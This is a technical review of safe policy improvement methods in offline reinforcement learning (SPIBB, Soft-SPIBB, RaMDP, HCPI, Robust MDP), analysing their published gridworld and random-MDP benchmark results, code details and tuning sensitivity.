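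Laroche and colleagues say that Basic RL produces catastrophic policies fairly often, but they don't report how many runs fell below the baseline, and readers can't work out that number from the 1%-CVaR curve.

### Robust MDP and the unexplored corner

Robust MDP did worse than Basic RL on both measures. Its 1%-CVaR curve lies below 0.25 (−0.75 on the normalised scale), the lowest performance shown on Laroche and colleagues' charts. The policies it learns stay around the centre of the grid instead of going to the goal.

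The baseline's trajectories often pass through the centre, so the counts there are high and the range of plausible outcomes is narrow. The data show that the reward there is zero. Some cells closer to the goal have fewer observations, and their worst case is much worse. Maximising the worst case therefore favours staying in the centre.

The size of the effect follows from the method's radius, which is about 7.1/√N for 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.1. Half of it is the probability that the worst case can take away from the intended move. Consider a move that succeeded in 75% of its observed tries:

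- With 22 observations or fewer, the plausible models include one in which the move never succeeds.
- With 100 observations, the worst-case success rate is still only about 40%.
- It takes 1,250 observations to bring the worst case up to 65%.

The goal is at least eight successful moves away, and the probability lost at each move can go to the worst cell on the grid. Rewards are uncertain too. Under the paper's definition, a plausible reward can differ from the observed one by up to the radius times the largest reward, so the worst case for a rarely tried state-action pair can include a negative reward found nowhere on the real grid.

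These scores hardly depend on δ and are for Robust MDP without its safety test. With the test, Robust MDP would have returned the baseline at all ten dataset sizes and scored exactly 0.4 in every run, which is safe but no improvement. RaMDP's test also failed every time, so the poor worst runs of these two methods don't contradict their original guarantees.

### The narrow setting at which RaMDP works

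RaMDP subtracts κ/√N(s, a) from each reward. Laroche and colleagues searched 21 values of κ between 0.0001 and 100. With κ up to 0.002, RaMDP performed very close to Basic RL. From 0.004 upwards, its policies avoided the goal, much like Robust MDP's. At 0.003 it worked very well, apart from the bad runs on small datasets.

Those bad runs are unsurprising because nearly every pair in a small dataset has a low count, so the penalties differ little between pairs. At κ = 0.003, a pair with one observation loses 0.003 and a pair with four loses 0.0015, a difference that a single lucky observation can easily outweigh.

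The sharp cut-off at 0.004 is harder to explain. At that setting, a pair observed at least once loses at most 0.004 per step, so even an endless run of such steps would lower the discounted return by at most 0.004 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.08. Reaching the goal is worth up to 0.6, so the policy should still head for the goal under the formula as printed.

A likely cause is how the code handles pairs with no data. *soft randomMDPs main*, a script for experiments on random MDPs, gives such pairs a count of 0.00001, since dividing by zero is impossible. At κ = 0.003 their penalty is then 0.003/√0.00001, or about 0.95. No dataset contains an action taken at the goal, because the trajectory ends there. If the gridworld code does the same and the solver applies the penalty to the goal state as well, the value of arriving is

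1 − 0.95 × κ/√0.00001

This is about 0.40 at κ = 0.002, 0.10 at κ = 0.003 and −0.20 at κ = 0.004. It changes sign at roughly 0.0033, between the setting that worked and the first one that avoided the goal. It would also explain why 0.003 behaves so differently from 0.002. With only 0.10 left to gain at the goal, the small penalties along the way start to matter.

This explanation is a reconstruction; the paper instead attributes the avoidance to the penalty being too high. If the reconstruction is right, the range is narrow partly because the value 0.00001 happened to be used, and a version of RaMDP that treats the goal correctly could be easier to tune. Laroche and colleagues released code for both gridworld experiments but not for the parameter search, so anyone who wants to check this would have to rebuild the search.

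The comparison with SPIBB is still fair on the practical question of tuning. RaMDP needed κ to be almost exactly right, while SPIBB was safe on this grid with N∧ anywhere from 5 to 100, apart from the slight exception at 10 trajectories. Laroche and colleagues suspected that the gridworld favors RaMDP, because they had seen it fail more often on random MDPs.

### HCPI at a confidence of 10%

Laroche and colleagues chose δ = 0.9 for HCPI as a compromise. The mean was highest at δ = 1, where the confidence is zero, but the method was then strongly unsafe on small datasets. The charts show the doubly robust version, which combines the importance weights with an estimated model to reduce noise.

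At δ = 0.9 the test no longer protects against overestimation, yet the results were nearly safe. This may be because ten of the eleven candidates contain some share of the baseline, and a mixture that follows the baseline even part of the time will usually leave a bad loop and eventually reach the goal. If this explanation is right, the safety came more from the mixing than from the statistical test, but the published curves can't separate the two effects.

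HCPI also has less data to learn from, because it must set some aside for the test. This may partly explain why it is slow to improve on small datasets. On large ones, it did slightly better than Basic RL but stayed well short of optimal.

### Data from a random policy

The proof for Π_b-SPIBB requires that the baseline collected the data. To see how much this matters, Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment with datasets from a uniform random policy, which takes each of the four actions a quarter of the time. They kept the same grid and the same 0.4 baseline for SPIBB to fall back on, and set N∧ to 20 for the main comparison.

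Basic RL changed the most. Its performance now improved steadily with more data, and it was safe from 100 trajectories on. This fits the explanation above, because a random policy has no rare actions. After a few dozen visits to a cell, it has tried every action there several times, so the state-action pairs with a single observation disappear together.

Random trajectories are also longer, so counting trajectories is a little misleading. If a blocked move leaves the agent in place, a random walk from one corner to the other takes about 107 moves on average. Even with the 50-move limit in the code, 100 random trajectories would give more than 40 observations per state-action pair on average. The baseline probably needs 20-odd moves per trajectory, so 100 baseline trajectories would hold perhaps half as much data or less, concentrated on the actions it takes most often.

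The other methods lost ground or gained nothing:

- RaMDP no longer improved on Basic RL. When every action in a cell has about the same count, every action gets about the same penalty, and the penalties stop carrying useful information.
- HCPI found it harder to improve on the baseline. With random data, the baseline's own importance weights are no longer all 1, so mixing a candidate with the baseline does less to steady them. A policy that always takes one particular action gets a factor of 4 for every step that matches, which comes to about a million after ten steps.
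- Robust MDP was still too poor to appear on the 1%-CVaR chart.

Both SPIBB variants clearly beat the other algorithms on the 1%-CVaR, even though the theorem no longer applied to either. However, they were not completely safe when N∧ was 10 or less and the dataset had 20 trajectories or fewer.

A rough count suggests why those numbers occur together. Ten random trajectories provide between five and eleven observations for the average state-action pair, depending on whether the 50-move limit was in force. Many pairs then pass a low threshold at the same time, each with only a handful of noisy observations. With the same number of trajectories from the baseline, the pairs that pass are mostly the baseline's usual actions, and the unfamiliar ones remain below the threshold. The threshold itself did less to exclude dubious actions than it seemed to, because the baseline already rarely took them.

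Π_b-SPIBB also now performed slightly better than Π_≤b-SPIBB, reversing their earlier order. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the bias that had helped Π_≤b-SPIBB. A low count in data from the baseline suggests that a reasonably good policy avoided the action, whereas in data from a random policy it suggests only that the agent seldom reached that cell or happened to choose other actions there.

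With random data, the looser variant, Π_≤b-SPIBB, can make a mistake that was unlikely with data from the baseline. Suppose the baseline nearly always goes up in some cell near the goal, but the random data include only a few attempts to go up there, and those went badly. If another action in the cell is well sampled and looks better, Π_≤b-SPIBB never goes up, whereas Π_b-SPIBB goes up as often as the baseline does. In data collected by the baseline, the action it takes most often in a cell would almost never have too few observations.

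Laroche and colleagues conclude that the requirement matters mainly because it ensures that the dataset covers the routes the baseline usually takes. On a 25-cell grid, a random policy covers those routes along with everything else, so the experiment supports this conclusion only for data with full coverage. It doesn't test larger problems, where a random policy might almost never reach the goal and a different but competent policy might never visit the cells the baseline relies on.

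## Random MDPs with weak and strong baselines

The gridworld has one layout and one baseline, and either could have favoured SPIBB. In the same 2019 paper, Laroche and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on randomly generated MDPs, using nine levels of baseline quality η from 0.1 to 0.9 and eight dataset sizes from 10 to 2,000 trajectories. They ran each of the 72 combinations 100,000 times.

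### The generator

Each state has four actions, and each action has four possible next states. The released code, *garnets.py*, picks them at random, cuts the interval from 0 to 1 at three random points, and uses the lengths of the four pieces as the transition probabilities. The largest probability averages 0.52 and the smallest 0.06, so a typical action has one likely outcome and at least one that could easily be absent from a small dataset.

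The reward is 1 for entering the terminal state and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.95. To make the task hard, the program tries every state except the initial one as the terminal state, computes the optimal performance for each, and keeps the state with the lowest. It skips any state whose optimal performance is below 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, since even the best policy would take too long to reach it.

The paper gives the number of states as 50 in the main text and 25 in the appendix on MDP generation. *garnets.py* takes the number as an input, so it doesn't show which is right. *soft_randomMDPs_main.py*, which runs the later Soft-SPIBB experiments with the same generator, sets it to 50. That is probably the right figure for 2019 too, and the 25 may come from an earlier version. The same script passes state 24 to Robust MDP as the terminal state. This may be another leftover, since state 24 is the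 last state of a 25-state MDP when numbering starts at 0, but the number would also fit the gridworld.

Laroche and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the size of the MDP had little effect on the results, so the discrepancy is unlikely to change the ranking. It does affect how well a dataset of a given size covers the state-action pairs, since there are 200 pairs with 50 states and only 100 with 25.

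The appendix reports an average optimal performance of 0.6, with surprisingly little variation between MDPs. This matches the gridworld, but the figure may describe the 25-state version. The paper doesn't give the performance of the uniform random policy. A value near 0.2 is plausible, because a policy scores 0.2 if it has a 1-in-80 chance of reaching the goal on each move, and the goal is harder to reach than the average state, which comes up once in 50 moves. The examples below assume 0.2 for the random policy and 0.6 for the optimal one.

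### Building a baseline of a chosen quality

The target for the baseline is

ρ_baseline = η × ρ_optimal + (1 − η) × ρ_random

Many different policies have this performance. Laroche and colleagues construct one in two steps:

1. **Softening.** Start from the optimal values Q*(s, a) and give each action a probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)), a rule known as a softmax. A very large β gives the optimal policy and β = 0 the uniform random one. Lower β until the policy's performance is halfway between the target and the optimum.
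2. **Randomisation.** Pick a state at random and move 0.1 of probability from its best action to another random action. Repeat until the performance has fallen to the target.

For η = 0.9, the first step ends with performance 95% of the way from random to optimal, and the second lowers it to 90%. For η = 0.1, the first step ends at 55%, and the second lowers performance to 10%.

The released code carries out the second step differently, multiplying the best action's probability by 0.9 and rescaling all four probabilities to sum to 1. The table shows one shift in an invented state with β = 50, assuming the paper's version happens to pick the worst action as the recipient.

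| Optimal value | After softening | After one shift, paper | After one shift, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 68.6% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| 0.58 | 25.3% | 25.3% | 27.1% |
| 0.55 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 6.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.5% | 10.5% | 0.5% |

In the paper's version, a single shift can turn a bad action that the baseline almost never takes into one it takes regularly. In the code, bad actions stay rare, and the order of the three inferior actions never changes. The program would have to pick the same state ten times before the best action stopped being the most common. If the released code produced the published results, the baselines were more orderly than the paper suggests. Laroche and colleagues tried several ways of constructing baselines and noticed moderate sensitivity to the choice.

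### What this construction favours

In these baselines, the common actions tend to be good ones, especially when η is high. This helps any method that stays close to the baseline. Suppose a dataset contains 50 visits to the state in the table, with actions drawn from the softened probabilities. The expected action counts are about 34, 13, 3 and 0. With a threshold of 10, Π_b-SPIBB can move probability only between the two best actions, whose values differ by 0.02, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. Basic RL may prefer the third action after three lucky outcomes and lose 0.05. If the fourth action appeared once and went well, Basic RL might choose it and lose 0.10.

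A softmax baseline also makes the data very uneven. In a 2018 workshop version of the paper, Laroche and colleagues collected 12 million trajectories on a gridworld with a softmax baseline. Some state-action pairs occurred in every trajectory, some about once in a million, and some never. Rare pairs like these misled Basic RL on the gridworld.

A real baseline, such as a hand-written rule, might take the same poor action every time it reaches a certain state, and the random MDPs provide little evidence about that case. The workshop paper tested it in a gridworld with a penalty for hitting walls. Laroche and colleagues built a second baseline that tended to walk along the walls, so that its most likely action was not always the best one. They wanted to expose a weakness in Π_0-SPIBB, a third variant that never takes a bootstrapped action unless every action in the state is bootstrapped. With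 higher thresholds, Π_0-SPIBB excluded the optimal actions at a certain dataset size because they were rare, and its performance dropped sharply.

With this baseline and a threshold of 5, the worst 1% of runs for Π_b-SPIBB and Π_≤b-SPIBB averaged only 5 points below the baseline, on a task with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. Laroche and colleagues attribute even this gap to noise in the evaluation. The safety of these two variants therefore does not seem to depend on the baseline favoring good actions, although the evidence is from a single grid.

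### Weak baselines

At η = 0.1, Basic RL and RaMDP performed best, both on average and in their worst runs. The SPIBB variants, with N∧ = 10, were too conservative on small datasets but caught up on larger ones.

The weak baseline scores about 0.24 on the assumed figures, barely more than the random policy, so a learned policy has to be very bad to fall below it. The baseline also tries every action fairly often, which helps Basic RL just as the random data did on the gridworld.

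SPIBB mostly copies the weak baseline until it has enough observations of the state-action pairs. A baseline that scores 0.24 takes perhaps 65 moves to reach the goal, or about 35 if the code's 50-move limit applies. At that rate, the average pair would need between 35 and 65 trajectories to reach the 11 observations that the code requires at this threshold.

The way the baseline was built makes the wait for enough data longer. The second step lowers the baseline's quality from 55% to 10% entirely by reducing the probability of the best actions, so in many states the best action is probably one of the less common ones. In those states, SPIBB has less data on the action that would most improve the policy.

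### Strong baselines

The order changes at η = 0.9. In the 2019 results, Π_≤b-SPIBB had the best mean, followed by RaMDP, Π_b-SPIBB and, close behind, Basic RL. Laroche and colleagues judged every method unsafe on the 1%-CVaR except the two SPIBB variants. Soft-SPIBB later beat both variants on a version of these MDPs with a second goal, and *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* added more algorithms to the comparison in 2022.

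A policy can improve only slightly on a strong baseline but can do much worse. Under the assumed figures, the strong baseline scores 0.56 and the optimal policy scores 0.60, so the largest possible gain is 0.04, while a policy that never reaches the goal loses 0.56. The weak baseline (η = 0.1) scores 0.24, so the possible gain is 0.36 and the possible loss is 0.24.

Basic RL has access to the baseline only through the data, so it has to relearn what the baseline already does well. Suppose it learns a policy with a performance of 0.50, which is three quarters of the way from random to optimal. That policy's normalised score is 0.72 against the weak baseline and −1.5 against the strong one.

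The strong baseline also provides less data per trajectory because it reaches the goal quickly. Ten of its trajectories contain roughly 130 to 150 moves, compared with 350 to 650 for the weak baseline, and most of the strong baseline's moves repeat the same few good actions. Two results at "10 trajectories" can therefore come from very different amounts of information, which may explain part of the difference between the weak and strong baselines.

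A further problem is that, with so few moves spread over 50 states, the baseline may never have visited some of them, and an unlikely outcome can still take the new policy there. All actions in such a state have the same estimate, and *spibb.py* breaks the tie for Basic RL by always taking the first action on its list, while SPIBB follows the baseline. The two approaches are about equally good when the baseline is weak, but when it is strong, Basic RL replaces the baseline's good choices with an arbitrary action, which it may repeat indefinitely if the action leads back to the same state.

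This may also be why RaMDP did worse here than on the gridworld. A slip on the grid moves the agent by one cell, usually to a state the baseline has visited, whereas a rare outcome in a random MDP can lead to any state. RaMDP penalises unfamiliar actions, but its estimated model contains no transitions to states that never appeared in the data, so it cannot avoid them.

Laroche and colleagues mapped the 1%-CVaR for all 72 combinations of η and dataset size. With κ at 0.003, the value that had worked on the gridworld, RaMDP was unsafe over a large part of the map, where η was high or the dataset small. It was also clearly unsafe with κ at 0.002. Π_≤b-SPIBB was safe everywhere on its map, which, taken literally, means that fewer than 1% of its runs fell below the baseline in each combination.

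That figure is an average over MDPs as well as datasets. A method that failed on every dataset from one MDP in 200 and never failed on the others would have a failure rate of 0.5%, but anyone facing one of those MDPs would be certain to get a worse policy. Because every run used a new MDP, the results don't show whether failures are concentrated in this way or spread evenly across MDPs. Repeating the experiment with many datasets from each of a few hundred MDPs would show which is the case.

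A map for the hardest setting, η = 0.9, also shows how Π_≤b-SPIBB depends on its threshold. The method was slightly unsafe at low thresholds. Higher thresholds removed the unsafe results and still allowed some improvement, so the method doesn't become safe merely by returning the baseline.

### How normalisation magnifies losses at high η

A policy that loses an amount L in absolute performance has a normalised score of

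−L / [(1 − η) × (ρ_optimal − ρ_random)]

The factor 1 − η is 0.9 for the weakest baseline (η = 0.1) and 0.1 for the strongest (η = 0.9), so the same absolute loss looks nine times as large for the strongest. This ratio doesn't depend on the assumed performances, but the other figures in the table do. The last column gives the delay in reaching the goal that is equivalent to the loss at a score of −0.5.

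| η | Baseline performance | Score for an absolute loss of 0.02 | Absolute loss at a score of −0.5 | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.18 | 27 moves |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.14 | 11 moves |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 5.6 moves |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | −0.17 | 0.06 | 2.6 moves |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | −0.50 | 0.02 | 0.7 moves |

Normalisation only divides by a positive number, so it cannot turn a gain into a loss. RaMDP's worst runs therefore do fall below strong baselines, and this finding is not an artefact of the scale. The size of the losses is harder to compare across settings, because the same absolute loss can be barely visible on the map at η = 0.1 and conspicuous at η = 0.9. Multiplying each normalised score by 1 − η makes the settings comparable by expressing every score as a fraction of the distance from random to optimal performance.

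This supports the remark by Laroche and colleagues that −0.5 is still a good performance at η = 0.9. A policy with that score reaches the goal less than one move later than the baseline, on a path of about 12 moves. For someone deciding whether to replace the baseline, though, the relevant comparison is with the possible gain. The loss is 0.02, half of the 0.04 that a perfect policy would gain.

If −0.5 is acceptable for SPIBB, it is also acceptable for Basic RL and RaMDP, so what matters is how far below −0.5 their worst runs fell. As with the gridworld, the paper plots this but gives no table of scores.

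The remark about −0.5 also uses a looser standard than the maps, because it relies on the theorem's allowed loss ζ. It is presumably about Π_b-SPIBB, the only variant the theorem covers, whereas the claim of safety everywhere on the map is about Π_≤b-SPIBB. Laroche and colleagues say that the theory predicts the loss, but the bound only permits it, and also permits much larger losses.

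## Soft-SPIBB on random MDPs, with known and estimated baselines

With a count threshold of 10, SPIBB treats a state-action pair with nine observations exactly like one with none, and a pair with a dozen like one with thousands. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this cut-off with an error budget. Every state gets the same budget ε, and changing an action's probability uses up some of it. The cost is the size of the change times the estimation error for that action, so the new policy has to satisfy

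Σₐ e(s, a) × |π_new(a | s) − π_baseline(a | s)| ≤ ε

in every state. The user chooses this ε, which has nothing to do with the ε in the SPIBB proof. At ε = 0 the method, called Soft-SPIBB, returns the baseline, and with a very large ε it becomes Basic RL.

The error shrinks with the square root of the count:

e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) × log( 2 |S| |A| / δ ) )

The first version of Soft-SPIBB's error bound limits the error in an action's estimated value, as a fraction of V_max, assuming the decision-maker follows the baseline afterwards. A stricter version limits the error in the transition probabilities and has the same factor of 2^|S| inside the logarithm as the SPIBB bound. For 50 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the first version is about 4.2/√N and the second about 9.3/√N, so the same ε allows less than half as much change under the second.

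The table uses the first version to show how much probability the method can move from one action to another when both have the same count. The SPIBB column uses a threshold of 10.

| Count of each action | SPIBB | Soft-SPIBB, ε = 0.5 | Soft-SPIBB, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | none | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 4 | none | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 9 | none | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 16 | all | 0.24 | 0.94 |
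| 100 | all | 0.59 | all |

Soft-SPIBB therefore allows larger changes from the baseline than SPIBB does on rare actions, and can allow smaller ones on fairly common actions. An action with no data has an infinite error, so Soft-SPIBB keeps its baseline probability.

Nadjahi and colleagues point out that Π_b-SPIBB is a special case of this scheme, with an infinite error for every bootstrapped pair and an error of ε/2 for every other pair. The changes within a state add up to at most 2, so well-sampled actions can never exceed the budget.

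### The exact and approximate versions

Both versions of Soft-SPIBB repeat SPIBB's two steps, but in the second step they look for the action probabilities in each state that give the highest average Q within the budget. In every round, the budget limits the total distance from the baseline, so it doesn't grow from one round to the next.

Exact-Soft-SPIBB solves the second step as a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The absolute values in the budget are not linear, so the program adds one variable per action that must be at least as large as the increase or decrease in that action's probability. The weighted sum of these variables must stay within ε.

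Approx-Soft-SPIBB uses a faster rule of thumb, which the appendix by Nadjahi and colleagues gives as pseudo-code. In each state, it proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the baseline's probabilities, with a remaining budget E equal to ε.
2. Take the action with the lowest Q as the source. As the target, pick the action with the largest gain in Q divided by the target's error.
3. Move as much probability as the source has, but no more than E/(2e) for either action's error e.
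4. Subtract the cost from E and repeat with the next-worst action as the source.

The four-action example from the description of SPIBB shows how the two versions differ. Actions 1 to 4 have estimated values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and baseline probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the rarely tried actions, 1 and 4, have an error of 2, the others have an error of 0.5, and ε = 1. The approximate version then makes three moves.

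| Source | Target | Probability moved | Cost | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | Action 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 × (2 + 0.5) = 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Action 2 | Action 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Action 3 | Action 4 | 0.0875 | 0.0875 × (0.5 + 2) = 0.22 | 0.13 |

Action 3 is the first target, even though action 4 has the higher value, because moving probability from action 1 to action 3 gains 2 at an error of 0.5, a ratio of 4. Moving it to action 4 gains 3 at an error of 2, a ratio of 1.5. On the third move, the limit for action 4 is 0.35 / (2 × 2) = 0.0875.

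| Action | Baseline | Π_b-SPIBB | Π_≤b-SPIBB | Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Exact-Soft-SPIBB | Basic RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Average estimated value | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.29 | 3.43 | 4.0 |
| Budget used | 0 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 1 | 2.15 |

The approximate version leaves more than a fifth of the budget unused because it takes two conservative shortcuts. The limit of E/(2e) is too strict when the errors differ, since the remaining 0.35 would have covered a third move of 0.14. The rule also counts the 0.0875 that passes through action 3 twice, once when it arrives and again when it leaves.

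Soft-SPIBB raises the probability of action 4 from 0.2 to 0.29 or 0.43, which neither SPIBB variant does, and this is the most important difference between the methods. Soft-SPIBB gains much earlier if action 4 is the best, but if the action's high estimated value comes from one or two lucky observations, the new policy takes a bad action more often than the baseline did.

Soft-SPIBB's budget limits the damage from a lucky observation but doesn't prevent it. In the left-or-right example, the two lucky tries to the right cause Exact-Soft-SPIBB, with an error of 1/√N and ε = 0.2, to raise the probability of going right from 0.10 to 0.31. This lowers the true performance from 0.57 to 0.51. SPIBB with a threshold of 5 stays at 0.57, and Basic RL falls to 0.30.

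Scholl (2021), in *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, reports that the released code differs from the paper in two ways. If the best target cannot take all the available probability, the code moves as much of the rest as it can to the next-best target, whereas the pseudo-code goes on to the next source. This makes no difference in the four-action example. The code also solves the linear program with an interior-point method instead of the simplex algorithm named in the paper, though both should find the same solution.

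### Why the 2019 experiment has a second goal

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2018), in *Soft Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, had tested early versions of the method on a gridworld, with more than 8,000 runs per algorithm. At a moderate budget, these versions were safe and did best on small datasets, but Π_b-SPIBB did better than the plain versions on larger ones. The baseline was a softened copy of the optimal policy, so the actions it rarely took were mostly bad, and being free to take them more often was a disadvantage.

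One remedy they tried in 2018 was to subtract a multiple of the error from each action's value before choosing the target. This made the method less likely to choose rare actions and removed most of the disadvantage. They also predicted that the plain versions would beat SPIBB on problems where the baseline doesn't already favour the best actions.

The 2019 benchmark creates such problems using the same random MDP generator and baselines as the SPIBB experiments. After building the baseline, Nadjahi and colleagues turn another randomly chosen state into a second goal, which also ends the trajectory with a reward of 1, and then collect the data. The new goal is easier to reach because the original was the hardest state to reach, but the baseline was built to reach the original goal and reaches the new one only by chance.

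The stated purpose was to show that Soft-SPIBB is less conservative than SPIBB but still safe. The second goal does make this visible, because a few trajectories that happen to end there reveal a much better route, made up largely of actions the baseline has no particular reason to take. SPIBB cannot move towards those actions until they pass the threshold, while Soft-SPIBB can start after the first observation.

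This is a reasonable test, because real baselines also miss opportunities that their designers didn't know about. But it changes the meaning of η, because a baseline labelled η = 0.9 is near-optimal only for the old goal. On the MDP used for scoring, it usually has more room for improvement than the label suggests, which makes the task easier than the η = 0.9 setting in the SPIBB paper. Scores from the two experiments are therefore not comparable, even though they use the same generator and normalisation.

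### Results of July 2019

The experiment covered the same 72 combinations of η and dataset size as the SPIBB comparison, again with 100,000 runs of each. SPIBB used a threshold of 10 and Soft-SPIBB an ε of 2. The table gives the ranking at η = 0.9.

| Method | Mean performance | 1%-CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Basic RL | Among the best two | Unsafe |
| RaMDP | Among the best two | Unsafe |
| Exact-Soft-SPIBB | Slightly above the approximate version | Slightly below the approximate version |
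| Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Clearly above both SPIBB variants | Clearly above both SPIBB variants |
| Π_b-SPIBB and Π_≤b-SPIBB | Below Soft-SPIBB | Safe |
| HCPI and Robust MDP | Poor | Poor |

Without the second goal, Π_≤b-SPIBB had the best mean at η = 0.9 and Basic RL was fourth. The second goal probably explains Basic RL's rise, since Basic RL and RaMDP ignore the baseline and head for that goal as soon as the data contain a route to it. Ignoring the baseline also hurts their worst runs. These rankings are from 2019, and Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, a heuristic variant from Scholl and colleagues, has since outperformed the other SPIBB methods on two benchmarks.

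Approx-Soft-SPIBB has better worst runs than SPIBB even though it restricts rare actions less. One likely reason is that it changes the policy gradually. If a misleading observation moves a quarter of the probability in some state, the policy still follows the baseline there most of the time, so it will usually leave a bad loop. SPIBB keeps to the baseline longer, but once a pair passes the threshold, it can receive all the movable probability at once, based on about a dozen noisy observations. Approx-Soft-SPIBB's better average policy also helps, because a run that has found the second goal can beat the baseline despite a few mistakes elsewhere.

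The threshold may have put SPIBB at a disadvantage in this comparison. Nadjahi and colleagues chose 10 after a search on random MDPs without the second goal, where it seemed the best compromise between average performance and safety. Lower thresholds had higher average performance in that search but were less safe. The best compromise could well be lower when there is a second goal to discover.

The 0.1%-CVaR, which averages the worst 100 of the 100,000 runs, is a stricter test than the 1%-CVaR. By this measure, Approx-Soft-SPIBB was slightly unsafe in only one of the 72 combinations, η = 0.9 with fewer than 20 trajectories. In each of the others, fewer than 0.1% of runs fell below the baseline, averaged over MDPs. RaMDP was unsafe wherever the baseline was strong and the dataset was small.

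The two methods also differ in how hard they are to tune. At η = 0.9, Approx-Soft-SPIBB's performance in its worst runs changed smoothly with ε, and the best values of ε were between 0.5 and 2, depending on how much safety one would trade for a better average. With RaMDP, the agent stopped trying to reach the goal once κ was 0.0035 or higher.

That cut-off fits the explanation suggested earlier for the gridworld, in which a penalty on the goal state makes reaching it worthless once κ is about 0.0033. In the search on random MDPs, RaMDP still headed for the goal at κ = 0.003 but no longer did at 0.0035. Finding the same cut-off in two different environments suggests, though only indirectly, that the cause is in the code, since the balance between penalties and rewards along the way should vary between environments.

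### One-step variants and running time

Nadjahi and colleagues also tested versions that stop after one round, because one of their two safety theorems covers only policies that look at least as good as the baseline in every state when judged by the baseline's estimated values. Scholl explains that the first round's policy meets this condition because that round uses the baseline's values. The second round uses the values of the first round's policy, and an improvement on that policy may not meet the condition relative to the baseline. The full versions depended on the other theorem, but Scholl and colleagues later showed that its safety claim does not hold.

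In the experiment, the one-step variant of Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which stops after a single round, was no safer than the full version, and with larger datasets its performance levelled off below the optimum. This is because it chooses each action as if the baseline took over immediately afterwards, so it can miss a route that pays off only if the policy also changes at later steps. Such routes are common with the second goal, since the baseline would soon turn back towards the old one.

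Exact-Soft-SPIBB was slow because it must solve a linear program for every state in every round, and with four actions each program has 13 constraints. On the gridworld, its running time grew in proportion to the number of actions. Approx-Soft-SPIBB took about twice as long as Basic RL but was faster than Π_b-SPIBB. Nadjahi and colleagues concluded that the exact solution improved the mean too little to justify the extra computation, and later experiments mostly use the approximate version.

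Speed matters in this kind of benchmark because of the number of repetitions. The experiments on finite MDPs needed 100 processors for 24 hours.

### When the baseline is unknown

SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB both need the baseline's probabilities as an input. If people made the decisions, as in medical treatment or human-operated dialogue systems, there may be a record of what they did but no written policy. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, therefore replaced the true baseline with an estimate from the same dataset:

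π̂_baseline(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. In a state with no visits, the estimate gives every action the same probability. SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB then run as before, with the estimate in place of the baseline.

With few trajectories, this estimate is crude. Ten trajectories from a strong baseline contain perhaps 140 moves, so the average state has about three visits. After three visits, an estimated probability can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. At 100 trajectories, with about 28 visits per state, the standard error for an action the baseline takes 70% of the time is roughly 0.09. At 2,000 trajectories it is about 0.02. These figures are for a state with an average number of visits, and states the baseline seldom visits need more trajectories to reach the same accuracy.

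Simão and colleagues used the same kind of random MDPs and the same eight dataset sizes, with two baseline qualities, 0.1 and 0.9, and ran each setting 250,000 times. They describe only the original goal, so their task is closer to the one in the SPIBB experiments than to the one with two goals. They set the threshold N∧ to 7 and the budget ε to 0.5, a quarter of its value in the 2019 comparison. A separate search with estimated baselines gave no reason to use different values.

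They also measured safety differently, plotting the 1%-quantile (the score that 1% of runs fall below) instead of the 1%-CVaR. The quantile is never lower than the CVaR, which averages the scores below it, so a method can look safer in these plots without having improved. But the quantile better indicates how often a method fails. If it is above zero, at most 1% of runs fell below the baseline, and if it is below zero, at least 1% did. It doesn't measure how bad the very worst runs were.

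### Known and estimated baselines compared

At η = 0.9, copying the estimated baseline gave mean performance slightly below the true baseline's on small datasets, but the difference soon disappeared as the data grew. The 1%-quantile was much lower when there were few trajectories, because a policy estimated from three visits per state is about right on average but can be badly wrong in a particular run.

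Both algorithms had slightly better means with the estimated baseline than with the true one, which surprised Simão and colleagues. They attribute this to errors in the estimate having unequal effects. The learned policy benefits in states where the estimate takes the best action too often, and it can choose routes that partly avoid the states where the estimate takes the best action too rarely.

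Another effect may contribute: in every visited state, the estimated baseline gives zero probability to actions that don't occur in the data. If the true baseline takes a poor action 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten visits contain no example of it. A method that knows the true baseline then has to keep taking the action 5% of the time, because it has no data on it, whereas the estimated baseline gives the action zero probability. In the other 40% of cases, the estimate is too high, at 10% or more, but Soft-SPIBB has at least one observation of the action and can move some of that probability elsewhere. SPIBB can't do this for a bootstrapped pair, so the effect should help Soft-SPIBB more than SPIBB.

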